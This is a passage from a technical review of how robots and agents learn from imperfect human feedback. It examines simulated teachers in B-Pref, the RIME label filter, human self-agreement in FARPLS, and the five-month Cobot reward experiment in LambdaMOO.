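In *Are You Sure?*, Scherf, Gasche and colleagues (2024) studied the cues more closely. They asked 27 people which of two fruits was heavier, or which of two briefly shown images contained more dots, and had them rate their certainty after each answer. A program that combined response time with video and sound predicted with 72.5% accuracy whether people it had not been trained on felt certain. Ten human observers, judging from the recordings, were 69.6% accurate. The program's accuracy was 71.3% with response time alone and only 56.3% with facial expressions alone.

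Accuracy varied widely between people. The response-time model was right about one participant 89% of the time but about another only 63%, while a model using facial expressions was right about that second person 82% of the time. A robot would probably have to learn how a particular teacher behaves before it could judge how certain she feels. Even a perfect model would only show her certainty, which, as the researchers point out, isn't the same as being right.

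The 2022 study did test one part of LUNAA's learning method on human advice. Scherf and colleagues recorded what people had said in the two colour rounds and replayed it to the algorithms for eight episodes, after which the programs continued alone. Using only consistency and reward as signs, LUNAA learned significantly faster than the schedule (medians of 4.6 and 5.3 on a measure whose unit they don't state) and faster than a program without advice. None of the people who had given the advice saw how the robot responded under LUNAA, so they couldn't object, explain or give up. The comparison also left out the behavioural cues.

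### Why the teacher's feedback alone is not enough

REPaIR and LUNAA both require a reliable task reward. LUNAA can detect hesitation or inconsistency without one, but after rejecting advice, the robot needs the reward to learn a better action.

Without an outside source of truth, a persistent error looks exactly like a preference. The teacher who approves of swinging the coffee cup behind the laptop may like that route or may simply not see the cup tilt. If she hits the wrong key one time in ten, both explanations predict "good" with a probability of 0.9. After n approvals, the evidence favours one over the other by a factor of

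(0.9 / 0.9)ⁿ = 1

In REPaIR's terms, the robot observes only F. After a thousand approvals, it is therefore as unsure as it was at the start whether F* equals F and nothing has corrupted it, or F* is the opposite of F in this state and Γ has reversed it.

A more flexible model of the teacher doesn't help by itself. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) lets the reliability β in the Bradley-Terry model vary with the pair of trajectories, since a teacher may know some parts of a task better than others. Her answers then depend only on the product

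β(A, B) × (R(A) − R(B))

If she picks A over B 73% of the time, the product of her reliability, β, and the difference in reward she sees between them is 1. She may have a β of 1 and see a difference of 1, or she may be half as reliable and see a difference of 2. If β can be negative, she may even prefer B and usually choose the wrong one. Her choices alone can't distinguish these cases, so to learn the reward, a designer has to restrict β in some way, for example by assuming that it is never negative.

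Adding more teachers doesn't settle the question either. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns a reward from several experts while estimating how much to trust each one, and reverses the answers of any who seem to answer backwards. According to its analysis, if the learned reward were moving towards the exact opposite of the true one, the same answers would make the reliable experts look adversarial and the adversarial ones look reliable.

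A task reward can break the tie because it doesn't come from the teacher, but it reflects only what its designer included. Suppose the coffee robot's reward counts spills and time, and the teacher criticizes a fast route because it passes too close to someone's arm. This route earns the highest total reward, so REPaIR would treat her preference as a mistake, give her criticism no trust, and turn it into praise. The narrow reference policy had the same problem, but the task reward affects what the robot learns as well as how a researcher scores the teacher. These methods seem safest when the robot can check success physically, as with the cup in the gripper, and when people don't care much how the robot does the task.

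### Trust that changes over time or between situations

In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) allow an adviser's reliability to change during a task, for instance because she gets tired. They assume she recommends an action with probability proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is the action's true value and λ is her reliability. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, she recommends each a third of the time when λ = 0, and 67%, 24% and 9% of the time respectively when λ = 1.

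The robot considers five possible values of λ, from 0 to 10, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after every suggestion. If only λ = 0 and λ = 1 were possible and equally likely, one suggestion of the worst action would raise the probability of λ = 0 to about 79%. Between suggestions, the robot can allow for a small chance that λ has changed, so that old evidence gradually counts for less.

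In a simulated chase, a robot without an adviser scored −10.7 on average. With a poor adviser (λ = 1), a robot that always obeyed scored −13.7, while one that estimated the adviser's reliability scored −8.0, the same as a robot that knew it from the start. When the adviser's reliability was constant, allowing for a 5% chance that it would change at each step lowered the score little or not at all.

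But all the advisers were simulated, and they erred exactly as the robot assumed. The robot also has to know the true values of the actions, at least approximately, before it can judge the advice. At any moment, the method uses one λ for every state. An adviser modelled this way makes most of her mistakes where little is at stake, whereas the colour sorters made theirs on the one choice that decided the outcome.

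*Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) estimates the reliability of experiences from the learner's own stability, without an outside check. For each state, the method tracks how much the policy changes between updates, whether the learner keeps preferring the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. It then gives less weight to experiences that look untrustworthy. The method uses ordinary reward signals rather than a human teacher's judgements. With a teacher, stability might be a poor guide, because a robot that receives the same wrong judgement every time could become just as stable as one that receives the right one.

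Some recent work still uses a much simpler adviser. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), trained networks give the advice, and a single parameter controls its accuracy. The robot stores the advice and reuses it when the situation recurs. This saves the teacher work, but it can also make a single mistake persist, because the robot keeps reusing the bad advice until something replaces it.

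An earlier method for demonstrations, ILEED, does estimate expertise by state. It represents each state and each demonstrator as a list of numbers, and computes expertise from how well the two lists match. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that these estimates can be badly biased if the demonstrators visited different parts of the task. If only one person steers the arm past the laptop, the method has nobody to compare that person with. The same would presumably apply to a household robot with a single teacher.

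Methods that look for bad feedback without modelling the teacher face a related difficulty when errors depend on features of the robot's behaviour. Such errors can be harder to detect because the algorithm may mistake their pattern for part of the task. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an algorithm designed for uniform noise on simulated teachers who made errors of this kind, but left how often non-experts make them to future user studies. For language models, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β from one comparison to the next according to how reliable the answer is likely to be, and *REALM* (2026) learns one reliability number per person. REALM can barely identify that number when there are only two possible answers.

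*Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* (Celemin and Kober, 2023) proposes a method in which the robot estimates two kinds of uncertainty, one from its own lack of experience and one from the ambiguity of what the teacher has shown it. The robot asks for input when it needs it most. In a user study, the method's components improved the teaching experience and reduced the amount of data the robot needed. In other experiments, the robot learned faster than with competing methods when its teachers were highly ambiguous. But a teacher who makes the same mistake every time isn't ambiguous, so the robot would have no particular reason to ask her again.

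## Mistakes in preference comparisons: simulated teachers and real ones

A robot that learns only from comparisons has no task reward to check its teacher's answers against, so designers have to account for her mistakes in their model of how she chooses. In the Bradley-Terry model, she is already more likely to err when she values the two options about equally. Some designers add a constant share of random answers to account for mistakes on easy pairs, and they usually test the resulting algorithm on simulated teachers.

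### A constant share of random answers

Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which implies an error rate of at least 5% on every pair. They cite no measurement for the 10% figure. They adopted the assumption after early experiments, but did not test removing it when they later removed other parts of their method to see what each contributed.

If P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's answer, the adjusted probability is

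P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05

The learner fits its reward function by minimizing a loss. For each comparison, the loss is −ln of the probability the learner gave to the person's answer. Suppose it estimates that clip A earns 10 more points of reward than clip B, and the person picks B. The plain model gives this answer a probability of 0.00005 and a loss of 10. With the adjustment, the probability can't fall below 0.05, so the loss is at most 3.

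The effect on learning is larger than it appears from these numbers, because the learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the slope of the loss. For a difference of 10, the slope is about 1 in the plain model but only 0.0008 with the adjustment, so the answer barely changes the estimate. For a difference of 1, the slopes are 0.73 and 0.61, so the answer keeps most of its influence. The adjustment therefore works as a mild filter that removes nearly all the influence of answers that are very likely wrong under the learner's current estimate.

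### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wanted a common test for comparison learners. They chose two simulated walking robots and two tasks for a simulated arm, and built teachers that calculate their answers from each task's true reward. The teachers choose between clips by the Bradley-Terry formula, but the total reward of a clip with H steps can give more weight to recent ones:

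R(A) = sum over all steps t of γ^(H−t) × reward at step t

The program then reverses the answer with probability ε. Every teacher except the oracle departs from perfect answers in only one way.

| Teacher | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | reverses one answer in ten on any pair |
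| Skip | minimum reward | gives no answer if both clips fall below it |
| Equal | minimum difference | declares a tie if the clips are closer than this |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | gives more weight to recent steps |

(The paper's appendix prints ε = 0 for Mistake, which would make it identical to the oracle and is presumably a misprint.)

With γ at 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. For Skip and Equal, the threshold is a tenth of the total reward the robot currently averages over a clip of that length, so it rises as the robot improves. None of these teachers changes its standard in any other way, and this change affects only whether the teacher states a preference, not which clip it prefers.

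With β set to 1, Stoc's error rate still depends on the size of the rewards. If two 50-step clips differ by 0.02 points per step, the total difference is 1 point and Stoc is wrong 27% of the time. If they differ by 0.1 points per step, it is wrong less than 1% of the time. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) avoids this by adjusting β until about 95% of the simulated answers agree with the reward. The error rate is then explicit, but the 5% figure is again an assumption about people.

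### How much each kind of error hurt

Lee and colleagues tested a version of Christiano's method and a newer algorithm called PEBBLE, in which the robot first explores widely without a teacher and then learns from comparisons. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues reported these results only as graphs, but Cheng, Xiong and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with most of the same teachers and printed the averages in *RIME* (2024). Walking tasks are scored out of 1,000, and arm tasks by success rate.

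| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| Mistake, 10% wrong | 749 | – | 93% | – |
| Mistake, 30% wrong | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

At an error rate of 30%, PEBBLE did far worse on every task, even though the researchers at least doubled the number of labels for high error rates. Short-sightedness did no clear harm outside the Walker task, and the drop there may be due to chance because the results varied so much between runs. Cheng and colleagues did not test Stoc.

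Equal and Skip did better on average than the oracle in three of the four tasks, though again with a lot of variation. Lee and colleagues also found this on the four-legged robot. A likely reason is that a learner treats every forced choice as evidence of a real difference, even if one clip was only slightly better. Letting people say that they can't decide may therefore help.

Both groups also tried label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, and found little or no benefit. Label smoothing isn't equivalent to assuming that some answers are random, though Lee and colleagues present it as following Christiano's example. In the earlier example, where the learner favors one option by 10 points and the person chooses the other, smoothing lowers the loss only from 10 to 9.5 and the slope from 1 to 0.95. A wrong answer still has nearly as much influence, so these tests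 don't show whether assuming that 10% of answers are random helps.

### How RIME filters labels

RIME, the method that Cheng and colleagues built on top of PEBBLE, uses the learned reward to decide which labels to believe. For each label it calculates

surprise = −ln(probability that the current reward model gives to this label)

It keeps the label if the surprise is below a threshold and reverses it if the surprise is above 6.9, which corresponds to a probability of one in a thousand. It discards everything in between. The threshold is

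threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + tolerance × s

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels it trusted at the last update and s is the standard deviation of the surprise.

The terms with ρ come from assuming that every correct label has a loss of at most ρ. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ), and the opposite, wrong label a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ). The surprise of a wrong label is therefore at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. This bound separates wrong labels from correct ones only if the model already predicts the correct labels well. Once ρ reaches 0.69, the loss when the model gives both labels equal probability, correct and wrong labels can be equally surprising.

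The tolerance starts at 3 and falls to 1 during training, so that the filter rejects fewer labels while the robot is encountering new situations. With ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, the threshold falls from 2.74 to 1.54. RIME would reject labels with a predicted probability below 6% at the start and below 21% at the end.

RIME worked well with simulated teachers whose errors were independent. At an error rate of 30%, it scored 741 on Walker, compared with 431 for PEBBLE with the same number of labels. It raised the success rate from 22% to 80% on the button task and from 9% to 59% on the hammer task. Reversing labels contributed to this improvement, since success on the button task was only 51% without it. RIME still needed many labels, and with half as many, its success rate on the button task was 39%.

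### When a surprising label is correct

RIME treats a label as probably wrong if it contradicts what the model has learned so far. That is reasonable when a teacher's preferences stay the same, as they did in all these simulations. But a teacher whose criteria shift will also give labels that contradict what the model has learned.

Suppose the coffee robot's teacher has preferred fast routes 200 times and now begins to prefer a level cup. If the model gives her new answer a probability of 5%, the surprise is 3.0 and RIME discards it. If the probability is 0.05%, the surprise is 7.6 and RIME reverses the answer, recording her first vote for a level cup as another vote for speed. Because RIME's tolerance for surprise falls during training, the problem is worse for teachers who become stricter as the robot improves.

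RIME can still learn new preferences. If two routes are equally fast and only one keeps the cup level, a model that rewards speed will give each answer a probability of about 50%. The surprise is then 0.69, well below the threshold, so the robot can start learning about the cup. RIME also selects pairs on which several copies of its reward model disagree, so many of its questions concern preferences it has not yet settled. It therefore hinders a teacher who reverses an established preference much more than a teacher who adds a new one.

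People do change their minds while comparing clips. One participant interviewed for *FARPLS* was comparing clips of a robot moving cans. At first he considered it essential that the robot not knock a can over, because he thought it couldn't pick the can up again. After he saw it pick up a fallen can, he gave collisions less weight. A filter trained on his early answers could flag his later, better-informed ones as mistakes.

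The order of the answers could help distinguish slips from a change in the teacher's criterion. Slips should be scattered through the session, while a new criterion should produce a run of surprising answers that fit together. The robot could also repeat an old question, which the teacher should answer as she did before if she merely slipped, but not if she has changed her mind. RIME's rule uses neither the order of answers nor repeated questions. Preference models whose reward changes over time at least allow for a change of criterion.

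The filter can also accept wrong labels that look plausible. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested RIME with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong, where the errors depended on the clips. In one version, the simulated teacher was wrong on exactly the pairs that the learner was least able to tell apart. These labels have a surprise of about 0.69, which gives RIME no basis for rejecting them.

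RIME learned much worse with some of these teachers, and in most settings a method with no filter did better. But on Walker, RIME coped better with errors linked to the force of the robot's movements than with uniformly random ones. The teacher who errs on the closest pairs is unrealistically bad, because a person who can't tell two clips apart should still be right about half the time.

### How well people compare robot clips

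Cheng and colleagues asked five students without robotics training to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, telling them only the goal. Nearly 40% of the students' answers were wrong when measured against a reward function that experts had written by hand. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

This is surprising if the errors were independent. The information in a yes-or-no answer with error rate e, measured in error-free answers, is at most

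1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At e = 0.4 this is 0.029, so 100 answers would contain about as much information as three error-free ones, which seems too few to teach a backflip. The students may have guessed on close pairs and been reliable on clear ones. If they guessed on 80 pairs and were always right on the other 20, their error rate would also be 40%, but their answers would contain as much information as 20 error-free ones. Or they may have had their own idea of a good backflip, in which case many of the "errors" were differences of opinion. The comparison with the hand-written reward can't show which explanation is right.

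Christiano and colleagues' results suggest that people can do much better than this. On eight simulated robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as an oracle's to equally useful, and on one task they were more useful, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. By the formula above, an 11% rate of independent errors would halve the information in an answer. However, the researchers did only one training run per task with human answers, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the tasks. In Atari games, people's answers were often less useful, and the researchers list human error, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling as possible reasons, but they did not measure any of these separately.

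*FARPLS* measured self-agreement directly. Forty-two people each compared 105 pairs of clips of the can task and then saw ten of the pairs again at intervals. Half used a plain interface and gave the same answer to 79% of the repeated pairs. The others used an interface that marked key moments and displayed unusual features of each movement, and they gave the same answer to 89% (p = 0.0046). If all changes were independent slips between two options, these figures would imply error rates of about 12% and 6%, but this conversion is rough because the labels also included ties.

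The 79% is close to the 76% for good-or-bad labels in the button study, although the tasks and participants were different. Each person had only ten repeats, so chance alone would spread individual scores by about 13 percentage points around the average. The actual spread with the plain interface was 15, so people in that group may have been more alike than their scores suggest.

The better interface also reminded people to pay attention after an inconsistent answer and began with pairs that differed clearly, so the extra information may not be the only cause of the improvement. People may also have answered more consistently but repeated the same errors, if they gave too much weight to the features the interface highlighted. The researchers had too little data to check the quality of the answers by training a reward model.

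People in both groups were fairly confident, with average ratings of 4.8 out of 7 for the plain interface and 5.3 for the other, a difference that could be due to chance. *FARPLS* suggests that the less consistent group may have been overconfident. But a rating on this scale doesn't correspond to any particular rate of self-agreement, so the ratings are weak evidence of overconfidence.

The interviews are more informative about persistent errors. Of the 21 people with the plain interface, 18 overlooked how much power the robot used, 14 overlooked contact force and 8 overlooked the gripper's orientation, while nobody overlooked collisions. Judged against a reference reward that penalized power use, the 18 who overlooked it would make the same mistake repeatedly. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks, since people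 can't see those forces in a video.

Figures for agreement between labellers are harder to find. *FARPLS* had at least five people label each pair and used their disagreement to decide which pairs to show next, but its results cover how consistently people agreed with themselves. Figures for how difficulty affects errors are also harder to find. Participants reported that some pairs were much harder to compare than others, which fits the Bradley-Terry model, but their reports don't show how quickly errors increase as two clips become more alike. A small difference in reward may also be easier to see than a large one.

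### Whether simulated noise predicted the results

The simulations correctly predicted that RIME would do better than PEBBLE with human answers, but they were less useful for predicting how much human error it could tolerate. With 500 labels on Walker, RIME's score fell from 909 to 493 when the simulated error rate rose from 10% to 30%. Given that drop, few people would have expected RIME to succeed on the backflip with 100 answers and an error rate near 40%, but it did. The tasks differ, so this isn't a strict test, but a single error rate clearly left out something important about the students' answers. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated noise that is closer to human error.

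Newer work has not settled the question. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used scripted teachers and language models. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) collected answers from five volunteers, but they could see each clip's total reward on the screen and use it when they were unsure, which should have made them more likely to agree with the reward. Even so, in some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement that earns a high reward can still look clumsy or indirect.

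Simulated mistakes rarely produce such majorities when one clip is clearly better. If five teachers each independently reversed 10% of their answers, most of them would choose the lower-reward clip in fewer than one pair in a hundred. Stoc could produce such a majority by chance on a very close pair, but if more teachers like it were asked, most would eventually choose the higher-reward clip. Asking more people who dislike clumsy movements would instead increase the majority against the higher-reward clip.

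## Cobot: a chat agent rewarded by its users

Most of the teachers described so far worked for a single session, which gave them little time to tire of the robot or change their minds about it. Cobot collected feedback for five months from people who rewarded and punished it as part of their ordinary social lives online. It was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, and everything it did appeared as a line of text.

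Papers on robot teaching cite the Cobot experiment even though Cobot was a chat agent. Koert and colleagues cite it for the claim that drift or bias in people's feedback can violate the assumptions of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying to collect as much reward as possible. Cederborg and colleagues cite it as evidence that people give more praise than criticism and stop praising an agent that seems to have learned its task. They see these habits as a reason to prefer policy shaping to methods that treat feedback as a quantity to maximize. Few robot studies have lasted as long as the Cobot experiment. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), for example, people taught a pair of robot arms over three visits.

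### What Cobot did and how people rewarded it

Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, describe a world laid out like a mansion, where users move between rooms, talk, and type gestures such as hugs. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty users. At first it only responded to people, by chatting or by telling them who interacted with whom. The researchers then let it act unprompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions:

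- staying silent
- starting a conversation about sports or politics (four actions)
- starting a "roll call", a word game in which users join in if they agree with a phrase (two actions)
- commenting on the mood in the room
- introducing two users to each other

Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted some common gestures as weaker signals, such as a hug for approval and a spank for disapproval. It credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action, even though it also replied to people who spoke to it. A user who hugged it for a witty reply might therefore have rewarded an earlier, unprompted remark about politics. Isbell and colleagues acknowledge this as a source of noise.

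The nine actions are broad categories, so a user could enjoy one roll call and dislike the next without being inconsistent. Because Cobot took its material from recent conversations and a daily newspaper, users rarely judged exactly the same thing twice. The researchers therefore couldn't measure how often users agreed with themselves, as Yu and colleagues did with repeated clips.

### A separate learner for each user

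Cobot learned a separate value function for each user, which estimated how much reward each action would eventually bring from that person. Isbell and colleagues expected users to have different tastes and didn't want the program to have to learn that it mattered who was present. Separate functions also kept each learning problem small and stopped the most active users from dominating Cobot's behaviour.

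For each user, Cobot recorded features of the situation, such as how busy the room was, how many of the user's friends were there, and whether there had been a recent roll call. Every feature had one weight per action, and a positive weight made that action more likely. One feature, the bias, was always 1 when the user was present, so its weights represented which actions the user liked regardless of the situation.

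When several users were present, Cobot mixed their policies. For the details, Isbell and colleagues refer to Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, who points out that different people's rewards are not comparable. Someone who gives rewards twice as large as everyone else's shouldn't get twice the influence. In Shelton's method, each person's votes for the actions add up to 1, and the probability of action a is a weighted average over the people present:

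P(a) = Σ αᵤ vᵤ(a) / Σ αᵤ

Here vᵤ(a) is person u's vote for the action and αᵤ is how much of their limited influence they use in this situation.

Suppose one user wants only roll calls and another wants roll calls half the time and silence the other half. If their votes have equal weight, the second user can get that mix only by rewarding silence until Cobot learns to cast all of that user's votes for silence. If the first user then leaves, Cobot stays silent all the time, which neither user wanted. Shelton solves this by estimating each person's overall preferences and recalculating the votes when the group changes, though his paper tests the method only in simulation. The example also shows that people may use rewards to steer the agent, and may change how they reward it when the group changes, even if they still want the same thing.

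### Five months of feedback

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment that ran from 10 May to 10 October 2000. Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them. About 95% of the actions therefore received no feedback.

| Events per user | Number of users |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 218 |
| 21 to 49 | 21 |
| 50 or more | 15 |

One user, identified as User M, accounted for 594 events, nearly a fifth of the total. For most users, Cobot learned a policy close to choosing at random. These users had given it little feedback relative to the number of weights it had to learn, which was 144 per user even with only 16 of the features. They also may not have had strong preferences.

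Cobot learned much clearer preferences for User M and for User S, who contributed 69 events. For User M, it gave roll calls a probability of 0.99. For User S, it gave comments on the mood in the room a probability of 0.38. Under random choice, each action would have a probability of 0.11. When either user was present, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's preferences.

The learned policies also matched the rewards the two users had given. This is good evidence that the algorithm worked, but weaker evidence that the users were happy with the result, because Cobot learned the policies from those same rewards.

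### Why average reward was a poor measure

Cobot's average reward fell, although researchers usually judge a reinforcement learner by whether its average reward rises. Isbell and colleagues nevertheless argue that users were not becoming less satisfied, and give two reasons why average reward was misleading. People's tastes may drift, so a feature they first enjoyed begins to irritate them. People whose tastes stay the same may also stop giving feedback once the agent does what they want.

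The second reason is easy to show with a small calculation. Let g be the share of actions that a user likes, p the probability that she rewards an action she likes, and q the probability that she punishes one she dislikes. If each reward counts as 1 and each punishment as −1,

average reward = g p − (1 − g) q

Suppose she likes 60% of the actions at first and responds to one action in ten. The average reward per action is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. Later she likes 90% of them but responds to only one in fifty. The average is then 0.018 − 0.002 = 0.016, a fifth lower than before, even though the agent has improved.

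Isbell and colleagues also plotted the average with punishments counted as positive amounts. This second average measures how much feedback people gave, and it fell too. Dividing the first average by the second would show whether the remaining feedback had become more or less favourable. In the example, this ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but it should have fallen if users had become irritated. The researchers don't report the ratio, though the axis of their graph starts at zero, which suggests that praise outweighed punishment overall.

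The graph also makes changes look smaller than they were, because each point averages all the feedback since the beginning. If the average were 0.10 after 30,000 actions and 0.08 after 60,000, the average for the second 30,000 alone would be 0.06.

### Satisfied, bored or simply absent

A change in feedback can have several causes, which should leave different traces in the data.

| Possible cause | Amount of feedback | User's ranking of the actions |
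|---|---|---|
| Her wishes changed | need not fall | changes and stays changed |
| Cobot now does what she wants | falls as Cobot learns | stays the same |
| Training Cobot is no longer new | falls even if Cobot learns nothing | stays the same |
| The social setting is different | varies with the setting | may change, then change back |

Boredom with one particular action belongs in the first row, because the user would then prefer Cobot to do something else.

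Isbell and colleagues see Users M and S as strong evidence that satisfied users give less feedback. Both gave feedback less often as the experiment went on, and Cobot had learned what they liked. This explanation is plausible, and *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports empirical evidence that people's feedback depends on how the learner currently behaves. But M and S may also have lost interest in training, or visited the Living Room less often. The papers don't report how many of Cobot's actions each was present for. According to the caption, the graph covers only actions that received feedback, but its axis runs to about 60,000, so it almost certainly includes all actions. If so, a user's average would fall just as much when she was absent as when she was present but gave no feedback.

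Satisfaction with a trained agent also probably doesn't explain why most of the other users gave less feedback, because Cobot had learned almost nothing about their preferences. Some may have liked its nearly random behaviour, but others probably gave up because their rewards seemed to have no effect. Isbell and colleagues had expected people to lose interest quickly if that happened. The overall decline doesn't show how many users gave up, because the 15 most active users gave around 40% or more of the feedback and could have caused much of the decline themselves.

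Some evidence suggests that novelty mattered. Before the reward experiment, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2000), in an earlier paper also called *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, found that interactions with Cobot rose from three to over 50 per 1,000 events in the room when it began to offer social statistics. Interest sometimes levelled off after new features arrived but stayed higher than before, so novelty was only part of Cobot's appeal. These figures count all interactions, though, and don't show whether people later rewarded Cobot less because it was no longer new. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, planned to add new actions to keep Cobot "fresh and interesting".

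Novelty can wear off quickly. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites a study in which people's interest in a task fell after their second interaction with a chatbot. Isbell and colleagues could have checked for this effect by plotting each user's feedback against the number of days since that user first rewarded Cobot. Feedback should have fallen soon after the first day if novelty was the main cause, even among users whose preferences Cobot never learned, but only after Cobot had learned what the user liked if the main cause was satisfaction.

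Asking people directly would also help. In *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026), one man ran with a robot pacemaker in five sessions and rated it on several scales. His rating for fun dropped slightly after the first session, while his ratings for helpfulness and trust stayed about the same. One runner is very little evidence, but separate ratings can distinguish fading novelty from dissatisfaction, which a single reward can't do.

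### Preferences that depended on the situation

Of the possible causes, the Cobot data best separate the social setting from the others, because the program recorded the setting. To find out whether a feature mattered to a user, Isbell and colleagues compared its weights with the bias weights. If a feature had the same pattern of weights as the bias, it did not change which actions the user preferred. They measured the difference as the angle θ between the two lists of weights:

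cos θ = (w_feature · w_bias) / (|w_feature| |w_bias|)

They looked for features with an angle of more than 10 degrees and weights that were not close to zero. For User M, the policy depended very little on the situation, and she seemed to like roll calls at any time. User O appeared to dislike them, particularly when there had been several already or when Cobot repeated the same one. User C's preferences differed when everyone in the room was making up roll calls. User P followed Cobot to its "home", a room where it was usually alone, and seemed to want different behaviour there than in the Living Room.

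If Cobot had recorded only the action and the reward, User O's preferences would have seemed to change. The same roll call might earn a reward early in the evening and a punishment an hour later. Because Cobot also recorded recent roll calls, a fixed preference for variety can explain both. Similarly, the advice from people who sorted by colour in Koert and colleagues' study looked random only because the robot did not record colour.

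These findings are only suggestive. The papers report no significance tests for the angles, and with so many features and users, some large angles could occur by chance. Isbell and colleagues say the results fit what they had seen of the users, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

The other people in the room could also affect how well Cobot served a user. If everyone's votes counted equally and User M shared the room with one person for whom Cobot chose at random, about 61% of its actions would be roll calls. With nine such people, the figure would be 30%. User M might therefore have given more feedback in a crowded room simply because Cobot did less of what she liked.

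### Nobody was shown changing their mind

The papers do not show any user's preferences changing over the five months. Isbell and colleagues say that drift was "difficult to quantify" and base their claim that it occurred on their own experience as users, on reactions to Cobot's earlier features, and on other objects in LambdaMOO that had lost their appeal. They knew this community well, so the claim deserves some weight, but later papers that cite Cobot as evidence of drift are relying on an informed observation rather than a measurement.

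The stability of User M's feedback is not well tested either. The researchers averaged her rewards for each action over the whole period, which would hide a change partway through. They could have compared her feedback in similar situations between the first and second halves. With 297 events in each half, an average of 33 per action, a large change should have been visible. User S's 69 events would leave fewer than four per action in each half, and most of the 254 users gave far less feedback than User S.

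## Feedback that changes with the robot's performance

Cobot's users rewarded it less over five months, and nobody could tell how much of the decline came from satisfaction. Researchers can partly answer that question with shorter experiments, because they control how well the robot performs. In several of these experiments, feedback was policy-dependent, meaning that a teacher's judgement of an action depended on how well the robot had been behaving overall. A teacher may praise a movement early on and criticize the same movement later without having made a mistake or changed her mind about the goal.

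### Rewards that became more frequent

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people trained Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. They could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse, and could attach it to a particular object, such as the bowl.

The number of rewards people gave Sophie per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as people got used to the task. By the third quarter, many people gave about one reward for every action. Many people also tried attaching rewards to objects at first, but stopped after rightly concluding that these rewards had no special effect on Sophie's learning.

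Thomaz and colleagues attribute both changes to the teacher's mental model of the learner. Some participants said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping, even though Sophie didn't react to it immediately. That may well be true, but the main evidence for it is the interviews. If people mostly respond to good moves, they will also give more rewards simply because the robot makes more good moves. The count includes both positive and negative rewards, so it shows that people became more active but doesn't show that they judged any action differently.

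### A virtual dog with three different pasts

To find out whether a robot's performance changes how people judge an action, researchers have to keep the action the same and vary what came before it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues did this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares.

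Each participant learned beforehand that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels such as praise and treats on one side and scolding and a mild electric shock on the other.

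The dog made three scripted runs. In the first two, its behavior matched its label. In the third, the dog took the alright detour regardless of its label, so all participants judged the same first step.

| The dog's first two runs | Mean feedback on the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

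Feedback after bad runs differed from feedback in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. TAMER's function H(s, a) can't represent this difference because it allows only one amount of approval for a given action a in a given state s.

The paper doesn't state how many people took part, but the means, standard deviations and test results would fit groups of roughly 15 to 20. The evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence that people praised the improved dog. The praise was significant only in a one-sided test (Z = 1.71), and the gap between the mean and median feedback suggests that a minority punished the step heavily. Participants had both heard that the dog was bad and watched it behave badly, so the experiment can't show which made them lenient.

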